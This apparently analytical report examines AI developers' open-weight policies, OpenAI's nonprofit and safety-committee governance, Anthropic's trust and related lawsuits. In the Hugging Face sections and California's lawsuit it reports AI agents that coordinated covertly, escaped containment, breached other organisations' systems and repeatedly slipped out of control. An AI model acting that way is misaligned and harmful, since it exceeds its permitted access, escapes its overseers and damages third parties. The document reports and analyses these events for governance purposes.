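Amodei's critics asked who would benefit from his proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford the new rules. Amodei gives the critics some support when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", because the leader stays ahead if everyone slows equally.

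But Anthropic has also accepted a delay that its rivals did not have to share. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, it postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had already proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would bind Anthropic too. Smaller developers would need an exemption like the one Belfield proposed.

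### Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, which commits it to sharing the benefits of AI but not the models themselves. It publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models and keeps those of Gemini private. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that the challenge was to keep powerful systems from bad actors while letting good actors use them. He was also among the first to support Amodei's essay. According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed versions of the proposal within hours.

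Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has a simpler policy on weights. In early 2025 he said it would publish the weights of each version of its Grok model once the next was fully out. It published Grok 2.5 that August, a month after launching Grok 4, so the public model was well behind the one xAI was selling. Musk criticised OpenAI for abandoning openness, but his policy also keeps xAI's best model closed.

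Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026 for its own models, concerns human control of AI rather than access to it. The draft, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

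### Developers that still publish weights

Chinese companies have released most of the best open-weight models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without Muse Spark Open and the American startup Reflection's new model, Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, alarmed Silicon Valley because it nearly matched the best American models.

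The French company Mistral also publishes weights, though not for all its models. In February 2024 it sold its first Large model as a closed product, partly through Microsoft's cloud, even though OpenAI's GPT-4 was more capable. In October 2026 it announced Mistral Large 4 before releasing the weights, and Meta released a stronger open model first.

| Developer | Promise about access | Main restriction | Reason given | Who can overrule it, apart from governments |
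|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Superintelligence for everyone, and some open models | Keeps Muse Wonder's weights private | New safety concerns (2025) | A board reviews releases, but Zuckerberg holds most votes |
| Anthropic | None on open weights | Keeps all Claude weights private and vets users of its riskiest models | Misuse, and the impossibility of recalling weights | A trust that elects directors |
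| Google DeepMind | Benefits for humanity | Keeps Gemini's weights private | Misuse by bad actors | Alphabet's board and founders |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Weights of each Grok after the next is out | Keeps the newest Grok's weights private | Waiting for the next version | Musk controls the company |
| Microsoft | Support for open models | Draft limits on what its models may do | Human control of AI | Its board |
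| Mistral | Models that customers can run themselves | Keeps some commercial models closed | The need for revenue | Nobody, once the weights are out |

Outside these companies, only a government can reverse a decision to restrict access, and in June 2026 the American government used its power to demand more restriction.

### Two letters in one week

The arrival of Kimi K3 prompted many companies to defend open weights in a public letter, published on 24 July. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Meta, Google, OpenAI, SpaceX and Mistral. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), as the letter is titled, argues that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. The signatories accept that nobody can recall the weights once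 they are released, or easily trace modified copies, but they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that more people will find flaws in a model they can examine. They asked the US government to fund computing power and shared datasets, and to avoid premature restrictions.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei agreed with much of it but not with its claim that wide access helps defenders, which he wanted to see tested. OpenAI signed, although two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

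On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published a second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools would be used if a slowdown ever became necessary.

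The two requests are compatible, since a government could leave today's open models alone and still prepare to slow the development of much stronger ones. Truthout objects that neither letter would change who owns the most powerful systems. It argues that open models would spread through the economy while the leading companies kept the data centres and helped write the rules for slowing down. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open supports part of this objection. Developers can get the weights through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all signed the first letter and all earn money when customers rent machines to run a model.

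One reply is that open weights reduce the owner's power even when ownership stays the same. In June Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everybody within hours of a government order. Nobody could do that to Muse Spark Open, because a hospital could run it on its own computers. Limits on pace would also restrict the companies whose employees asked for them. Public ownership would not guarantee the public a say either, as the White House's secret framework shows.

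This reply works for models that people can download but not for the strongest models, because neither letter asks a company to publish those or to share decisions about who may use them.

### What predicts a turn towards control?

The idea that developers close models once they become capable enough to be dangerous fits some cases better than others. Meta's tests of Muse Wonder and Anthropic's treatment of Mythos Preview both fit. Muse Spark fits less well, because if it was too capable to publish in April, the later version that Meta published in October should have been too. The extra safety training could explain the difference, but a skilled user can remove it. Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi K3 is also evidence against a general rule that developers close models as they approach the frontier.

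Commercial position fits more of the cases. Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) notes that Meta's Llama models lagged behind the rest of the industry when Meta published them. Meta began to close its best models when it had something to sell, and it already had Wonder for paying customers when it published Muse Spark Open. xAI also publishes its old models and sells its new ones, and Mistral kept a model closed even though it was not the most capable on the market. A company that is behind can use open weights to win developers from its rivals. Fortune (2026) reports that Zuckerberg presents open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot.

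Incidents explain OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's six-week delay better than money does, because both slowdowns put the companies at a competitive disadvantage. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei cited the same breach. But Zuckerberg published his case for wide access only days after a Meta model had hacked another company, according to Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026). An incident may therefore persuade a developer to slow down without persuading it to restrict its customers.

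Government pressure explains the customer lists of June and July, but Anthropic had launched Glasswing and Meta had closed Muse Spark before the government stepped in. Officials disagreed about whether AI development should slow down. In a September 2026 letter, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on slowing down (New York State Assembly, 2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration saw a slowdown as a threat because China would not join it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that, after Amodei's essay, Trump rejected the idea and Chinese state media called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. The federal government's secret framework leaves out open-weight models, which gives developers a small reason to publish their models'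 weights.

Commercial position is the best single predictor of whether a developer keeps its weights private, but the evidence is weak. Four yes-or-no explanations can combine in 16 ways, and the table has only six developers. The explanations also tend to go together, since the company with the most capable model usually has the most to sell and attracts the most attention from officials. The developers also copy and respond to one another, so they are not six independent cases. Meta's policy changes are more informative because the same person ran the company throughout, but its models became more capable in the same period that it started selling them. It would be a clearer test if Moonshot's models became more capable than those of the American companies. If Moonshot still published its weights, capability would look much less important as an explanation. If it kept them private, both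 capability and commercial position would remain possible explanations.

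## Can a company's own boards and trusts hold it to its promises?

Apart from governments, an AI company's own directors are best placed to overrule its decision to restrict access. OpenAI's directors have unusual powers, because a charity controls the company and a committee of that charity can stop a release. They must also put the company's mission ahead of profit when they make decisions about safety. But they have no specific duty to keep AI available to users, and the public knows very little about what they did before OpenAI's worst accident.

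### How the nonprofit controls the company

Until October 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the management of the whole business. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since controlled a separate company, OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out how:

1. The Foundation holds a special class of the PBC's shares, called Class N. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give them up.
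2. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them.
3. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of change, such as selling major assets or weakening the rights of the Class N shares.
4. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the Foundation's board, has a right of approval over what the PBC does about safety and security.

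Shareholders can remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), this takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation owned 26% of the shares when the restructuring took effect. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. Removing all nine of the PBC's current directors would take at least two years, and the Foundation would choose every replacement. Investors could still remove one or two directors who seemed too devoted to the mission, and the threat of removal alone might make others more careful.

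A bigger weakness is that the two boards have almost the same members. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. When they consider removing a PBC director, they are judging themselves or their colleagues. Not For Private Gain argues that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's power to hire and fire is effectively meaningless.

### The terms that California and Delaware obtained

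The attorneys general of both states tried to guard against this with conditions. These are the most important paragraphs of the California memorandum:

- **Paragraph 8.** On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
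- **Paragraph 9.** The Foundation and the PBC must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, including in the development of models.
- **Paragraph 10.** The SSC's chair can't be a PBC director, but may attend the PBC board's meetings and must receive the information that its directors receive.
- **Paragraph 11.** The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
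- **Paragraph 13.** The PBC must give the Foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- **Paragraph 14.** Within a year, the Foundation must have a second director who doesn't sit on the PBC's board.
- **Paragraph 17.** At least once a year, the PBC must publish a report showing its progress toward the mission.
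- **Paragraph 19.** The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the PBC, a change to the mission, a reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California.

Another paragraph requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their duties to each. The PBC's own chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers.

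Delaware obtained nearly the same terms. Attorney General Kathy Jennings reviewed the plan for a year with help from independent lawyers and a financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Her office's summary is clearer than the California text about the 2018 Charter, because it describes the PBC as "using" the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. Delaware law also makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone.

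### What the terms leave out

None of these terms gives users a right to keep their access or the public a say in restricting it, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not claim otherwise. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said his office had secured the proper use of charitable assets, priority for safety and a commitment to stay in California.

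Suppose OpenAI withdrew a model from every hospital outside the United States because it feared that hostile governments would use the hospitals' accounts. The memorandum wouldn't require OpenAI to warn Bonta, consult the hospitals or give them a hearing, though it would require the Foundation to give Bonta 21 days' notice if OpenAI wanted to move its headquarters to Nevada.

Paragraph 8 may even leave the hospitals worse off. A PBC's directors usually balance several interests, including those of users, but on safety and security matters paragraph 8 requires them to consider only the mission. The rule was meant to stop shareholders' profits from influencing safety decisions, but it also excludes a customer's interest in access unless the directors see that interest as part of the mission.

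Delaware describes OpenAI's mission as including the safe "distribution" of the technology, and OpenAI promises in its Charter to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. A director guided only by the mission should therefore consider the people who would have to do without a model. But neither the mission nor the Charter sets a minimum level of access. The directors could decide in good faith that humanity would benefit more from medicines that a few laboratories develop with AI than from a more capable public chatbot.

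The SSC might have the power to protect users from losing a model. If withdrawing a model for security reasons counts as an action "relating to safety and security", the committee's right of approval under paragraph 9 would let it refuse. Outsiders can't tell whether the right extends that far because, as Not For Private Gain (2026) points out, OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The published terms spell out only the power to add restrictions, by requiring safeguards or halting a release.

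There are good reasons for this one-sidedness. In 2025 the main worry was that commercial pressure would override safety, and a company that sells access already has a financial reason to provide it. A guarantee of access might also have given OpenAI's managers an argument against every delay the SSC wanted. But the commercial incentive protects big customers far better than small ones, and it does not protect them when the government wants a restriction, as OpenAI's customers found in June.

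OpenAI did consult the public in 2025, through a commission whose members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta. According to OpenAI, the commission considered how the company's philanthropy could address long-term systemic problems. It was not asked who should be able to use OpenAI's models. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the commission's guidance was nonbinding, and that it recommended consulting communities extensively about how AI affects them. That recommendation concerned the Foundation's grants.

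### How the Safety and Security Committee has used its powers

The SSC began with much less authority. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, Bret Taylor chaired it, Altman was a member, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman left the committee that September, the same month as the unpublished board resolution. Zico Kolter now chairs it. According to OpenAI, he headed Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department when he joined the board.

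The best evidence that the SSC acts is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

Two formal delays are more than many critics expected. But Kolter did not say in his testimony which models the committee held back, for how long or why. The number of releases it reviewed is also unknown, so two could be a large or a small share. The lack of pushback might mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily tolerate.

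A few months later, a harder decision came up over whether to release Astra. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, writes that the SSC has the final say over releases such as Astra, which OpenAI launched in early September. By then OpenAI had judged that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities, and the Hugging Face incident was less than two months old. If the committee does have the final say, it allowed the launch. Its reasons might have been good, but users who wanted the model sooner and critics who wanted it stopped would both have to guess at them.

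### Staff, conflicts of interest and the October deadlines

The SSC's members are part-time directors who must oversee a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists the people the Foundation had hired for other work: leaders for its programmes on health, AI resilience and civil society, a finance chief and a director of operations. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

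Not For Private Gain suspects that the PBC has broken its duty under paragraph 13 to support the Foundation, but the fault may lie with the Foundation's own board. The board has the final say on what resources the Foundation reasonably needs, so if the SSC has no staff, that is most likely because the board has not insisted on any. Nine of the board's directors also run the PBC, and this is the kind of failure one would expect when the two boards overlap.

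Money could also affect the directors' judgment. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten people on the Foundation's board in early September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez, who runs the bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, had joined in July. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* links their appointments to OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. The advocacy website *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the California memorandum, while Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned Cerebras shares. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides which directors qualify as independent.

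These ties create different incentives. Nubank and BNY are both OpenAI customers, so their chief executives, who sit on the board, have a reason to resist a restriction that would affect banks. Small firms and hospitals have no comparable representative on the board.

The Foundation has a financial reason to favour speed. It will receive additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, which put the company at $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would value it at roughly $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that this incentive could bias the SSC's decisions about releases.

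OpenAI met the deadline for a second separate director about seven weeks early. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) until 2021. He joined the SSC and can attend the PBC board's meetings without a vote. He also works for CAISI, the government's AI testing unit, where he must stay out of anything involving OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, and numerically it is, because the other nine directors can outvote Christiano and Kolter if they vote together. But the Foundation could have chosen someone less critical. When he joined, Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level.

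The PBC's first annual report was due by late October 2026. It had not appeared as of early September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI published it on time. Not For Private Gain called for the report to explain what counts as a safety and security decision, when the SSC had used its powers and what staff the committee had. A report without those details could meet paragraph 17's requirement and still leave the public unable to judge the committee.

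### The Hugging Face incident

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 copied some of its private code, and also got into OpenAI's own internal systems. The incident is the most informative test of OpenAI's safety governance so far, because its staff had several chances to stop the agents. Not For Private Gain assembled the sequence from OpenAI's technical report and other public accounts:

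- **12 May:** The agents began to exchange messages with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. A team noticed that month but didn't realise how serious it was.
- **27 June:** Staff linked suspicious activity to one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.
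- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. In a court transcript dated 12 May, Kolter describes the SSC's two delays.

The first public sign of the SSC's involvement came on 21 July, ten weeks after the agents started exchanging messages, when OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June, whether it had heard about earlier escapes, or whether it agreed to resume the evaluations on 7 July. Kolter had made no public comment by September, according to Сизов.

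If the committee knew about the warnings and let the tests continue, its members misjudged the danger, and more expert directors such as Christiano could help. If nobody told the committee, the problem is how information reaches it, and a better director wouldn't have known either. The second explanation seems more likely, because the staff who handled the warnings didn't think they were serious enough to stop the evaluation. The memorandum wouldn't have prevented this, because paragraph 10 entitles Kolter only to the information that the PBC's directors receive, which doesn't help if managers tell those directors nothing. The Foundation could use paragraph 13 to get its own staff inside the company, but it would have to ask for them first.

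This also shows a weakness in the SSC's power to halt releases. Releases are scheduled, so managers know when to bring them to the committee. The decisions that led to the attack were day-to-day choices about unreleased models, made by the people running the tests. The SSC's authority covers development as well as release, but it can't veto decisions it doesn't know about. Requiring staff to report every escape to the SSC's chair within a day would place little burden on OpenAI.

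California sued over the incident on 16 November, and Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). If he is right, the PBC's directors failed to meet paragraph 8's requirement that the mission come first.

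OpenAI rejects this account. In The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for something every major AI lab had found. The article also notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI has published a technical report and paid for an independent one, which is more than many companies do after an accident. But Pusateri described what the company did after the attack and didn't say what its directors knew before it.

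### When a board used its strongest power

OpenAI's board has used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, once. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The nonprofit board had undisputed authority to do this and owed no duty to investors. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned as chief executive in less than a week. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board, and Bret Taylor became its chair.

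OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for the new board, had found that the old board had the discretion to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not make it necessary. The directors therefore lost for practical reasons, because OpenAI would have been worth little without its staff and its main source of computing power. The Foundation's power to remove PBC directors has the same weakness, because employees and investors could apply the same pressure if it removed Altman from the PBC's board against their wishes.

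The SSC still has some power. Delaying a model for a few weeks gives employees much less reason to walk out than losing their chief executive does, and Kolter's committee seems to have imposed such a delay at least twice. The 2023 directors gave staff very little explanation, so it was easy to believe the worst of them. A committee that published its reasons for a delay might get more support inside the company. Many AI employees signed the July 2026 letter about slowing down, so staff pressure could sometimes strengthen a cautious board.

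The events of 2023 suggest that OpenAI's board would find it hard to impose a long restriction that threatened the company's survival. One such restriction would be keeping OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence. Employees could leave for another developer, and investors could refuse to put in more money. Directors who wanted to keep that promise would need to prepare both groups years in advance.

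### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors, and in time a majority. The trustees choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the first five trustees and has since joined OpenAI's SSC.

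The trustees are more independent of management than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, because they don't run the company whose directors they choose. But they also have less direct control over its decisions. Kolter's committee can stop a particular model, whereas under the 2023 design the trustees' main power is to choose directors who might stop one. They couldn't have quickly reversed the choice of Project Glasswing's partners. If they thought Anthropic was giving too few organisations access to its best models, they could appoint a director who agreed with them and wait for the board to act.

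Shareholders can also change the Trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority could amend it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow as the Trust gained power. It presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. The trustees therefore have to consider how far they can go before shareholders unite against them. OpenAI's investors have no such power, because the PBC can't weaken the Class N shares unless the Foundation agrees. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 makes it harder to predict how its shareholders will act. Early investors knew about the Trust and accepted it, but later ones may care only about the share price. But a listing could also protect the Trust, because a supermajority is difficult to assemble from thousands of scattered shareholders.

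Anthropic's trustees have a regular chance to address the public, which the SSC lacks. Anthropic (2026) has published a *Public Benefit Report* and intends to publish one every year. The report assesses the company's progress toward five goals, including that everyone should share in AI's benefits. Anthropic wrote the assessment itself, but the trustees contribute about two pages of closing commentary. They could use that space to object if they thought the company was restricting its models too much or releasing them too soon. The SSC could do the same in OpenAI's annual report if the PBC gave it space.

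## Can outsiders enforce the promises in court?

People outside OpenAI can take it to court only if they have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. In 2026 a donor, several states, a group of subscribers and some campaigning nonprofits had cases against the company. Most wanted tighter limits on AI. Only the subscribers complained that they would get less AI. Their claim was that four developers had cooperated, not that OpenAI had broken a promise.

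### A donor: Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued it in August 2024. His complaint that November contained 26 claims. The judge left some of them, about competition, for a later phase of the case. On the eve of the trial Musk dropped his fraud claims, which left two for the jury to hear, as Business Standard's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* reports:

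- Breach of charitable trust means using money or property that someone gave for a charitable purpose for something else. Musk said that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had taken his donations to a nonprofit and turned them into an $800 billion business.
- Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

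As a donor, Musk had a much better case for standing than an ordinary critic of OpenAI. He asked for up to $134 billion, about 3,500 times what he had given, to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also asked the judge to restore OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. These remedies would have transformed the company without giving any user a right to its models.

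OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had made Musk such a promise, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). The jurors heard three weeks of testimony but never answered that question, because the verdict form required them to decide first whether Musk had sued too late.

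The cut-off for Musk's charitable-trust claim was August 2021, three years before he sued. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives a cut-off of August 2022 for the second claim. Musk argued that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its caps on profits. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors sided with OpenAI after less than two hours.

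The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, so nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. In Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" and said the jury had found that Musk's stories were not facts. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said there was no finding on breach of trust. The jurors did have to reject Musk's account of the timing, but Molo is right that they made no finding on breach of trust, because the form told them to stop once they had found a claim too late.

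Musk promised to appeal. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested he would find it difficult, and appeal courts do rarely overturn findings of fact. He also had a procedural problem, because a party normally can't appeal until the whole case is over, and other claims were still pending. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the two claims he had lost. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary, the judge had not granted this by mid-August and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. (The appeal that made news in July was in a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.)

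The pending claims are about competition. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft stifled rivals, partly by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding them. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that in July she appointed a retired judge to mediate. A settlement could end the whole dispute without any court deciding what OpenAI promised.

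The verdict shows how hard it is to sue over a promise that a company abandons gradually. OpenAI began discussing limits on openness in 2016, created a for-profit arm in 2019 and restructured in 2025. A donor who sued after the first step might not have been able to show a breach, and one who waited until the change was obvious could miss the deadline to sue. The same could happen with a "temporary" limit on access that a company renews every few months.

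### Why attorneys general can sue when the public can't

A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to sue on their own behalf, and OpenAI's nonprofit is meant to benefit all of humanity. If every beneficiary could sue, a charity might spend its money on lawyers, so enforcement falls mainly to the state's attorney general. California's attorney general also has this power over nonprofits from other states that hold assets in California, which matters because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation.

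Others with a special interest can sometimes sue too. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, from a coalition of nonprofits and labour groups, cites a 1964 case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, as authority for the attorney general's powers. In that case, California's Supreme Court let outvoted trustees of the college sue when the board's majority wanted to stop teaching osteopathy and teach conventional medicine instead. By analogy, a director of the OpenAI Foundation who thought the others were abandoning its mission might be able to sue them, though the other directors could argue that Delaware law applies instead.

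Everyone else has to persuade the attorney general to act. In April 2025, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition of about 60 members petitioned Attorney General Rob Bonta to sue before OpenAI restructured. A formal petition obliges him to respond but not to agree, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". That October, Bonta signed the California memorandum and let the restructuring go ahead. In May 2026, the coalition asked him to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the Musk trial, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

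Musk tried to bring California Attorney General Bonta into the lawsuit against OpenAI. In February 2025 Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case, citing the Eleventh Amendment, which shields states from many suits in federal court (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)). If an attorney general chooses not to enforce a charity's promises, the public's main remedy is to vote for someone else.

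An attorney general may also have reasons to go easy on a large employer. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that AI companies in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, but only after a very public accident.

The memorandum doesn't give more people the right to sue. Its only parties are the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit, and paragraph 23 applies its terms to them alone. A hospital that has lost access to a model therefore can't use paragraph 24, which sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. Paragraph 25 also rules out unwritten understandings. If OpenAI's lawyers had told the attorney general's staff during the negotiations that the company would always keep a free version of ChatGPT, he couldn't enforce that as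 part of the deal.

California Attorney General Bonta has more freedom than OpenAI to reopen the matter. Under the document he signed, his decision not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. If the company hid something important about who really controlled it, he could argue that he was no longer bound. But he would be using a power meant to protect charitable assets. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes OpenAI's pledge that its assets are "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose. A judge can check whether money has left a charity much more easily than whether the public has received enough AI.

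### California's suit over safety promises

When Bonta sued on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, he used laws that apply to any business in California. News reports of his complaint describe two claims, and neither needs the memorandum:

- The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents into other organisations' systems without permission.
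- A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta says that OpenAI's unsafe testing puts businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk.

The first claim relies on what OpenAI told the public. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that the company gave assurances of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. A company's blog posts could therefore be more binding than they look, because a state can sue if a post misled people about what the company was doing, even though a reader can't sue over it for breach of contract.

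A nuisance claim could require a court to weigh empowerment against resilience, because Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could reply that the tests help defenders prepare for other people's AI, much as Jakub Pachocki argued in September. The judge would then have to compare a benefit and a risk that are both diffuse, and witnesses would disagree about both.

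Bonta wants the court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that he is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 occasions on which OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents, the Foundation and the PBC would together owe $400,000. If it counted one violation for each Californian who read a misleading statement, a million readers would bring the total to $5 billion. How the court counts violations therefore matters far more than the rate, though an order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either.

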